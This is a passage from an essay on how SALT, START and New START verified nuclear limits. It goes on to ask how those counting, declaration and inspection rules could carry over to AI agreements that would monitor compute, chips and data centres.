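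Mobile missiles required additional rules. The United States had first proposed to ban them, partly because it doubted it could count them, but the Soviet Union refused. Under the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, road-mobile launchers had to stay in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, holding no more than ten launchers each, except during permitted movements. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display certain mobile launchers or bombers in the open. For road-mobile launchers, crews had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and leave the vehicles beside the shelters or halfway out, where satellites could photograph them.

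Inspectors also counted mobile missiles where they were made. They watched the factory's perimeter and its one exit for large vehicles, where scales and measuring devices helped them tell whether a vehicle carried a missile. The final assembly plant gave a running total that they could compare with the declarations:

Missiles remaining = missiles at the start + missiles produced − missiles launched − missiles eliminated

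If bases and depots held fewer than this number, some were missing. Each mobile ICBM also had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, so inspectors could tell whether a missile was declared or extra.

American monitors had already done this work under the INF Treaty at Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains. Lifflander (2015) describes the "Votkinsk missile crisis" of March 1990, when a railcar carrying an ICBM left the plant during a dispute over inspection. He calls it a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

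The last addition was open telemetry. SALT II had not settled how much telemetry a state could encrypt. START required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests and hand over recordings afterwards, and it banned encryption and jamming. The treaty allowed exceptions for up to 11 flights a year. Analysts needed the data because the number of warheads attributed to a new missile depended on its throw-weight and on how many times it carried out the procedure for releasing an RV.

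### New START's declared loads

New START entered into force in February 2011 with three limits, which both countries had to meet by February 2018. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers, and 800 missile launchers and nuclear bombers in total, deployed or not. The third limit covered empty silos and submarines in overhaul, so neither side could keep a large reserve of launchers outside the count.

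Each missile now counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, so two missiles of the same type could count differently. Bombers remained an exception, and each counted as one warhead.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted on a missile | Fixed number for its type | Number declared for that missile |
| What inspectors confirmed | No more than the attributed number | Exactly the declared number |
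| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |
| Missile factories | Continuous monitoring for mobile ICBMs | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left |
| Telemetry | All test flights, with exceptions | Up to five flights a year |

According to the Congressional Research Service, when inspectors arrived at a missile base under the new rule, their hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its RVs. The hosts could cover the RVs, but the covers had to let inspectors identify the actual number. The order mattered because the hosts had to commit to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

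Ten of the 18 annual inspections could include a warhead count, and the other eight covered sites such as depots, test ranges and repair shops. The Congressional Research Service considers the 18 roughly equivalent to START's 28, because each of the ten combined two kinds of START inspection.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on some of them. If inspectors choose at random, their chance of finding at least one in ten inspections is:

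| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of detection in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

These figures assume that the state cannot remove the extra warheads before the count. A state that put two extra warheads on each of 40 missiles would gain 80 warheads and would probably be caught within a year. If it did this on only four missiles, it would probably go undetected for several years, but the eight extra warheads would hardly affect the balance between two forces of 1,550. This is close to the "adequate" verification that the Carter administration had claimed for SALT II, now applied to warheads.

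New START was less demanding in other ways. It did not limit spare missiles, though each had to be at a declared site or in transit between two. It also dropped monitoring at the factory gate. American officials accepted this partly because they had counted Russian mobile missiles for 15 years, and partly because Russia was now adding fewer than ten missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens. One inspector at Votkinsk recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect. The two sides still exchanged telemetry, but no longer used it to check any limit, and in practice they exchanged data on only one flight a year.

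The larger change was that the total no longer included warheads that a state had removed but could put back. START had counted each Minuteman III as three warheads, and the United States planned to keep 400 of these missiles with one warhead each. By refitting them all with three, it could add 800 warheads without building new silos. Inspections would have revealed the refitting while the treaty lasted, but the count did not reflect that possibility beforehand.

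Inspectors continued to use neutron detectors to show that an object was not a warhead. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that an American team had just used a new model in Russia for the first time.

### The dispute over converted tubes and bombers

To remove a submarine's launch tubes from the count under START, a navy had to cut the whole missile section out of the hull or cut up the tubes and the hull around them. Under New START, it could instead remove just the hatches, the fairings around them and, if present, the gas generators that eject the missile. It could keep disabled tubes on a submarine beside working ones after holding a single exhibition to show the other side how they differed.

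The United States used these rules to disable four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, or 56 in all. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were incapable of their old role. It also objected that the United States had stopped counting four silos by calling them training launchers. Adding these 101 items would have raised the American total from exactly 800 to 901. Washington replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements.

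The text favoured the United States, at least on bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state could devise its own conversion procedure, and the other side could ask for a demonstration but had no right to reject it. American negotiators wanted this flexibility because START's procedures were expensive and destructive.

Later evidence supports Russia on the engineering. The Air Force's estimate for restoring converted B-52s works out to only about $150,000 each. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert submarine tubes to accept more missiles, but barred committing any of it before March 2026, the month after the treaty was due to expire. At START's figure of eight warheads per Trident II, 56 restored tubes could hold 448 warheads.

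Inspectors could not settle this argument because they could confirm only that a tube was unable to launch a missile on the day they saw it, and Russia wanted to know how long it would stay that way. Under START, launchers had been cut up. Under New START, inspectors needed continued access to check that the tubes stayed disabled, and the dispute was still unresolved when that access ended.

### How the inspections ended

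The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021 but did not resume inspections. In August 2022 Russia formally barred them for the time being, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

In the last data both sides exchanged, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the limits but stopped providing data and notifications. In response, the United States withheld its own data, and later its notifications and telemetry.

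The limits therefore stayed in force for almost three years after the means of checking them had ended. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout the previous year, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Satellites could still show whether Russia had built many new launchers. But the last total Russia declared was one warhead below the limit, so adding warheads to even a few missiles would have exceeded it, and nobody outside Russia could count the warheads on each missile.

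New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but Trump turned this down. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) described two countries living without arms control.

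The two governments give different reasons why New START was not extended. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). He presumably meant the American ability to add warheads quickly to existing missiles and bombers.

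Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits, data exchange or inspections, and no negotiations had begun by December. The Associated Press points out in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The day after the meeting, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal at all, as Abdalla (2026) reported in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*.

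### What satellites can still show

Without inspectors or declarations, each side again relies only on its own national technical means. Today's satellites are far better than those of 1972, but they still show launchers and not warheads. They can also detect construction, such as a new silo field or a submarine in dock for work on its tubes.

Mobile missiles are harder to follow than they were under START. Russia no longer has to open shelter roofs on request or report when missiles move between bases. Analysts can still use what they learned from decades of inspections about each missile's size and each base's layout, but that knowledge will become less useful as new missiles replace the ones inspectors saw. The commitments in New START not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them have also lapsed. A separate 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches did not depend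 on New START.

The uncertainty about warheads is much larger. The American force planned under New START had 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs and 240 deployed Trident missiles. A Russian analyst who can count the launchers but knows nothing about the loads might assume one warhead per missile, for a total of 640. At START's old attributed numbers of three per Minuteman III and eight per Trident, the same missiles would carry 3,120. As in the 1970s, public documents help Russian analysts narrow such a range more than they help American analysts.

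Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, has proposed that the nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and pledge not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Satellites could check much of the freeze from the first day, because it covers large objects that analysts already count. Checking the pledge would require each side to declare how many warheads its missiles and bombers now carry and to let inspectors back in to count them.

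## What could be counted in place of AI capability

A government that wanted to limit a rival's AI would care most about what that AI can do, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. It could see buildings, cooling equipment and power lines from outside, and with more effort could track shipments of chips.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the model better at a task such as predicting text. Using the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference. Training and inference both need AI chips, the specialised processors that developers link together by the thousand to train leading models.

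Compute is the computing power that goes into this work. It has two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts all the arithmetic in a training run, while FLOP/s measures how much arithmetic a chip can do each second. The two are related as follows:

Training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

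The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If 1,000 H100s run for 30 days at half that speed, they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement prohibits an activity or requires permission for it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer that states limit capability directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft treaty therefore uses compute as "an available proxy". AI is harder than the nuclear case in this respect. A missile's owner knew how many warheads it carried, so a declaration and an inspection could eventually replace the attributed number. A limit on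 AI training would need a proxy even if every state were honest, because developers could not declare a new model's abilities in advance.

### Electrical power

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment gives a rough measure of its electrical power. Much of this equipment stands on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, uses commercial satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres.

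The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, which might have been as hard to tell apart as the Minuteman silos at Malmstrom if their rooftop cooling equipment had not differed. One building in the north zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment, while buildings in the other zones had far more. AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Cottier and Bye therefore thought it unlikely that the north zone held powerful AI chips, and left it out.

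For the other four finished buildings, they used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove. This gave a capacity of 286 megawatts (MW) for the computers inside. They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, and the fourth was due to open in December.

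The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after sale. They concluded that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The site therefore had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

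Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in a directory of data centres, also multiplies capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of server racks in use in the area. This is presumably why the four buildings' expected power use is 216 MW, about three-quarters of the 286 MW their cooling could support. Only the 286 MW came from the satellite images; the other figures depended on sales estimates and public reports, which a government trying to hide its capacity could suppress or falsify.

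The highest estimate is almost four times the lowest, and how much this matters depends on the rule. If all the chips worked together at half their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in 4 to 16 hours, so the site could break a limit of that size even if the lowest estimate were correct. But if a treaty capped each country's total computing power, this much uncertainty could conceal a large violation. The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger has far less computing power than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger and eight times the highest.

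The same amount of power can also support very different amounts of compute. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the 170 MW in use at Horinger would suggest 170,000 H100-equivalents. This is about twice Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than H100s. The rate can also change within a single site. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power use to double by early 2028, but its compute to grow by only three-quarters.

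Electricity records can also help find data centres, if the utility cooperates. An AI data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. A site with a steady load of 10 MW has enough power for 10,000 chips, but it may not have any.

### The size of a data centre

Horinger's north zone shows why floor area is a poor guide to computing power. Cooling equipment is a better guide, but it is less distinctive at smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer would see at data centres of three sizes.

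| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Rarely on buildings this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

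Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Their main evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's computer program, which looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

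A state could also hide a data centre better, for example by putting the chips inside a factory that already used a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

The number of sites also grows quickly as the minimum size falls. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023. This estimate is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites, but the number is still similar to the 1,527 ICBM launchers that the CIA counted in the Soviet Union in 1972. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and analysts would have to pick these sites out from millions of commercial buildings with similar power use.

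Missing a small site matters more because developers can divide a training run among several data centres, whereas each silo launched its own missile. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to spread its chips in this way.

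### The number and type of chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count new chips as they left, much as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk.

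Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that give a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing just 15 per cent of the total. They had looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

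Anyone counting chips also has to distinguish between types. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, and 1,000 B200s have as much computing power as roughly 3,300 of Huawei's 910Cs. An observer outside the building cannot tell which chips it contains. Sales records can help, and inspectors could check serial numbers.

Even the H100-equivalent can be ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, as Epoch AI does. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts from 16-bit speed. Suppose a chip matched the H100 at 16 bits but, unlike the H100, ran no faster at 8 bits. It would count as one H100 by the 16-bit measure and half an H100 by the 8-bit measure. Negotiators would have to choose a measure, just as the SALT II negotiators had to settle what "15 per cent larger" meant for a silo. Memory matters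 too, though Scher and colleagues consider it less important than speed.

Future chips might be able to report their own locations by exchanging messages with servers around the world. The time a chip took to reply would show roughly how far it was from each server. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret key, but if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips would probably need better protection against this.

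### The compute used in a training run

Training compute is a closer proxy for capability than power or chip count, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. An outside analyst can estimate only the maximum. At half their peak speed, Horinger's chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, but they might train one model all year or only answer users' questions.

To find out how a data centre's chips have been used, states would need access to the centre or reliable records from it. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a log of what its chips have done, and the other side reruns part of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip time is not enough for a prohibited run.

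A site that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the other side can confirm what the chips did for 99 per cent of that time, 72,000 chip-hours remain unconfirmed. At half the peak speed, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in that time, well below a limit of 10²⁴. But eight such sites with the same gap could together exceed the limit.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while the questions and answers that pass in and out of a model in use are small. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see the operator's code.

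Even with an exact figure for training compute, verifiers would still have to infer a model's capability. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but better methods and data can also improve a model, and they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

### What the proposals would count

Scher and Thiergart examine how states could check where chips are, whether known chips are being used in a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine, though they do not propose a treaty. The tests come closest to measuring capability itself, but inspectors would have to be sure they were testing the right model, and researchers still do not know how to test for many important properties.

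Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. States would declare what their large data centres were doing, and others would check both that the declarations were accurate and that no chips were missing from them. The evidence could come from six sources:

- security features inside the chips
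- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

In principle, each source could be enough to verify compliance if states developed it fully. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews soonest, but they could probably evade the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme, although they were the main evidence under SALT.

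The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has much more specific limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could use at most 10²³ FLOP to further train a model made before the agreement. This separate limit is necessary because 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them.

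The draft would also require any linked group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the largest group allowed without monitoring would need years to complete one prohibited run.

Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips in its larger groups, with their locations and types, and would then update it at least every 90 days. The state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, much as START kept counting Ukraine's missiles after their warheads were removed.

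Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only four set thresholds. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits on computing speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

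| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training needs a licence or monitoring above | Computing speed prohibited above | Computing speed needs a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None set | None set | None set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
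| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The strictest prohibition on training has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, which reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute would be dangerous. Satellites could probably find most sites above the two prohibited computing speeds, unless the owners had hidden them. Satellites could not reliably find sites of 16, 100 or 1,000 H100s, so the lower thresholds would depend on declarations, inspections and chip tracking.

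### What AI proposals take from SALT and START

Scher and colleagues cite START as a precedent for declaring where weapons are, inspecting them and setting limits below what states already have. They also cite its ban on keeping ICBMs at space-launch sites, which resembles their rule that states should try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. SALT I is one of their precedents for banning interference with national technical means. They caution that precedents show states can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

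None of these precedents concerns how many warheads to attribute to a missile. But the draft's compute thresholds depend on a similar convention, because they treat all training runs of a given size as equally dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten base their argument on supply chains and the physical signs of data centres, not on arms control treaties.

Baker made the most detailed comparison with nuclear verification in his 2023 study. He asked whether features built into specialised chips could help states verify rules on training that uses large numbers of those chips. He concluded that, after substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control. States would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secret data and code, and set up a limited verification system that they could expand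 later.

Baker draws several of his reasons from START. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states might also agree to disclose the locations of data centres. Inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design, which suggests inspectors could check chips without seeing everything on them. The two governments accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which supports starting with a limited system. He estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections states already accept for nuclear energy.

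The comparison has limits, some of which he points out. Training a model leaves no trace like the particles that inspectors can detect from uranium enrichment, and nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a computer was doing. On the other hand, the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than that of uranium. The preparation he called for has been slow. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the chip features, and thought good versions were still two to five years away.

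Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including START's. But neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows how well the systems would have detected such an attempt. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was tested more severely. Its early inspections covered only facilities that states declared, and in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

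An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous models require less compute, states would lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lost the ability to monitor declared ones.

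## Applying the counting rules to chips and data centres

Proposals for AI agreements have taken declarations, inspections and the ban on concealment from the nuclear treaties, but they make less use of the treaties' rules for counting silos and bombers. The table gives an AI counterpart for each of the main counting rules. Researchers have already proposed some of these, and the others are extrapolations from SALT II and START.

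| Treaty rule | Possible AI counterpart | Origin of the counterpart | How states could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type rule | Once one data centre has trained a large model, all of the same design count as able to | Extrapolation from SALT II | Satellites for buildings, inspectors for equipment |
| Attributed number for a missile | An agreed speed for each type of chip | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors, factory and sales records |
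| Attributed number for a bomber | An agreed capacity for each data centre | Extrapolation from START | Satellites for cooling, inspectors for chips |
| Functional difference on a bomber | Slow links between groups of chips at sites that only run models | Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors and cameras |
| Ban on concealment | The same ban, covering data centres | Scher and colleagues | Satellites for large sites |
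| Limit on spare missiles | Registration of stored, surplus and broken chips | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors and sales records |
| Ban on rapid reload | A limit on empty halls with power and cooling ready for chips | Extrapolation from SALT II | Satellites, then inspectors |

### What would make two data centres the same type

Under SALT II, one test with MIRVs made a whole missile type count as MIRVed. An equivalent rule for AI would count every data centre of a given design as able to train a large model once a developer had trained one in any of them. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from eight proposals include no similar rule.

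The SALT II rule worked because radar could detect a missile test from outside the country. A training run gives off no such signal, so other states would usually learn of one only when the developer announced the model or declared the run. A similar rule for data centres would therefore count those of a country whose companies publish their results but might miss those of a country that trains models in secret.

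States could avoid this problem by counting what a data centre is able to do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The United States briefly had such a rule. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes an executive order of October 2023 that imposed reporting requirements on cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s. A later order revoked the requirement in January 2025.

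Either version needs a definition of a type, and the most visible features are the least informative. If negotiators defined a type by its building, countries could apply the rule using satellite images. But the buildings in Horinger's north zone look much like the rest of the campus and probably hold no powerful AI chips. A definition based on the chip would be precise, but the same H100s can train a model one month and answer users' questions the next, so every site with H100s would count. The best definition would combine the chips with the links between them, which together largely determine whether a site can train a large model, but only someone inside the building can check that combination.

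Scher and colleagues use both features in their draft treaty. Chips form a "covered chip cluster" if together they exceed 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory. They count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if someone has networked them to share work. The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", so weather centres and physics laboratories would come under monitoring meant for AI developers. To soften this, the draft lets the agreement's technical body exempt safe activities and use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might think this different treatment unfair.

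A type rule would overcount the training capacity of companies that mainly run models for customers. Suppose a company has ten identical sites with 100,000 chips each and trains models at only one. The rule would count all million chips as training capacity, ten times what the company uses for training. Under the draft treaty this would make little difference to the company, since every large site needs monitoring anyway. Under a national ceiling on training capacity, it might have to close or alter sites. Reserving the other nine sites for customers would not help it stay under the ceiling, because they would count the same if it trained models there.

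Scher and colleagues come closest to a type rule when they suggest that large data centres once used to train leading models may need more monitoring than others. But they would judge each site by its own history, and a new site of the same design would have no such history.

### Agreed numbers for chips and sites

Attributed numbers are easier to apply to chips, because the H100-equivalent is already one. In the draft treaty, a site's capacity is the sum of its chips' H100-equivalents. For training runs, the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This stops a developer from lowering the count by switching number formats. START's formula for new missiles also took the larger of two figures.

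An agreed speed is an upper bound only if the chip cannot exceed it. A manufacturer could sell a chip with software that limits its speed, then remove the limit later. The safest number to use would therefore be the hardware's full speed, much as SALT II based its limits on the most warheads a missile had flown with.

To estimate training compute from chip speed, states would also have to agree on what share of peak speed the chips achieve and how long they run.

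Take a site with 100,000 chips, each credited with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an H100. If they run at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the result is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Forty per cent is a realistic figure. Scher and Thiergart assume almost the same in their calculations for Meta's large model Llama 3.1, where each H100 achieves 400 trillion operations per second.

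Outsiders would be least sure of the number of chips and the share of peak speed. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger ranged from 0.44 to 1.74 times its central figure. The same uncertainty about a central estimate of 100,000 chips gives a range of 44,000 to 174,000. The table shows the compute over 90 days if the share of peak speed is also uncertain.

| Chips | 30% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
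|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 174,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, and most of the spread comes from the number of chips. Whether this matters depends on the threshold. Every figure in the table is at least 100 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The site would exceed that limit in about seven hours in the central case and 21 hours in the lowest case. States could therefore agree, without a better estimate, that any site of this size can exceed the limit.

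Every figure is below the looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP that two other proposals use, but only because the example stops after 90 days. The site would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days in the central case, 133 days in the highest, and about two years and five months in the lowest. Negotiators would have to choose a period, and their choice could decide whether the site counted as able to break the limit. With a threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a period of 90 days, some estimates would be above the threshold and others below it, and only inspectors could determine whether the site was able to exceed it.

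If states counted every site as running at an agreed share of its peak speed, say 60 per cent, they would overcount most sites but would not need to estimate the best utilisation each cluster could achieve and how much power it would then draw. Baker and colleagues list how to make that estimate as an open research challenge.

States could also attribute a capacity to each building from its cooling equipment, without knowing what chips it held. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, the 286 MW of cooling at Horinger's four finished buildings would count as 286,000 H100-equivalents. That is three and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the three buildings in use. Such a rule would overcount China more than the United States, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. American negotiators might favour it for that reason, as their predecessors favoured rules that covered few Minuteman silos.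 China could object, or it could lower its count by letting inspectors count the chips.

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an attributed number. The nearest equivalent for AI would be chips that keep a tamper-proof count of their own operations. The H100 already has counters that could do part of this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because they are debugging tools and firmware can access them. Another design would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to disable the chip once an authorised allowance ran out. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely. On that schedule, states would have to rely on agreed numbers or inspections until the early 2030s.

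### Data centres that can only run models

An aircraft with a bomber's airframe could escape the SALT II count if a visible feature showed that it could not do a bomber's job. A company that uses a data centre only to answer users' questions would want a similar exemption from a limit on training capacity. The best candidate for the qualifying feature is the limit on links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose.

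Large training runs use many groups of chips at once. Each group holds a copy of the model, processes different data and calculates gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. The groups must combine their gradients before the next step, whereas groups that run a finished model can work alone.

Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, using groups of 128 H100s:

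- In training, each group sends and receives about 810 gigabytes (GB) of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction.
- In use, a group takes in about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second at 17 bits each, or 85 kilobytes (KB) per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic. Developers can reduce it by compressing the gradients and exchanging them less often, so Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13 megabytes (MB) per second. They suggested a limit of 125 KB per second, or one megabit per second. That is enough for users' questions but about 100 times too slow for training, even with the reduced traffic. They estimated that a training run of about 70 days would take about 20 years under this limit. Links within each group could still run at 400 Gbit/s or more.

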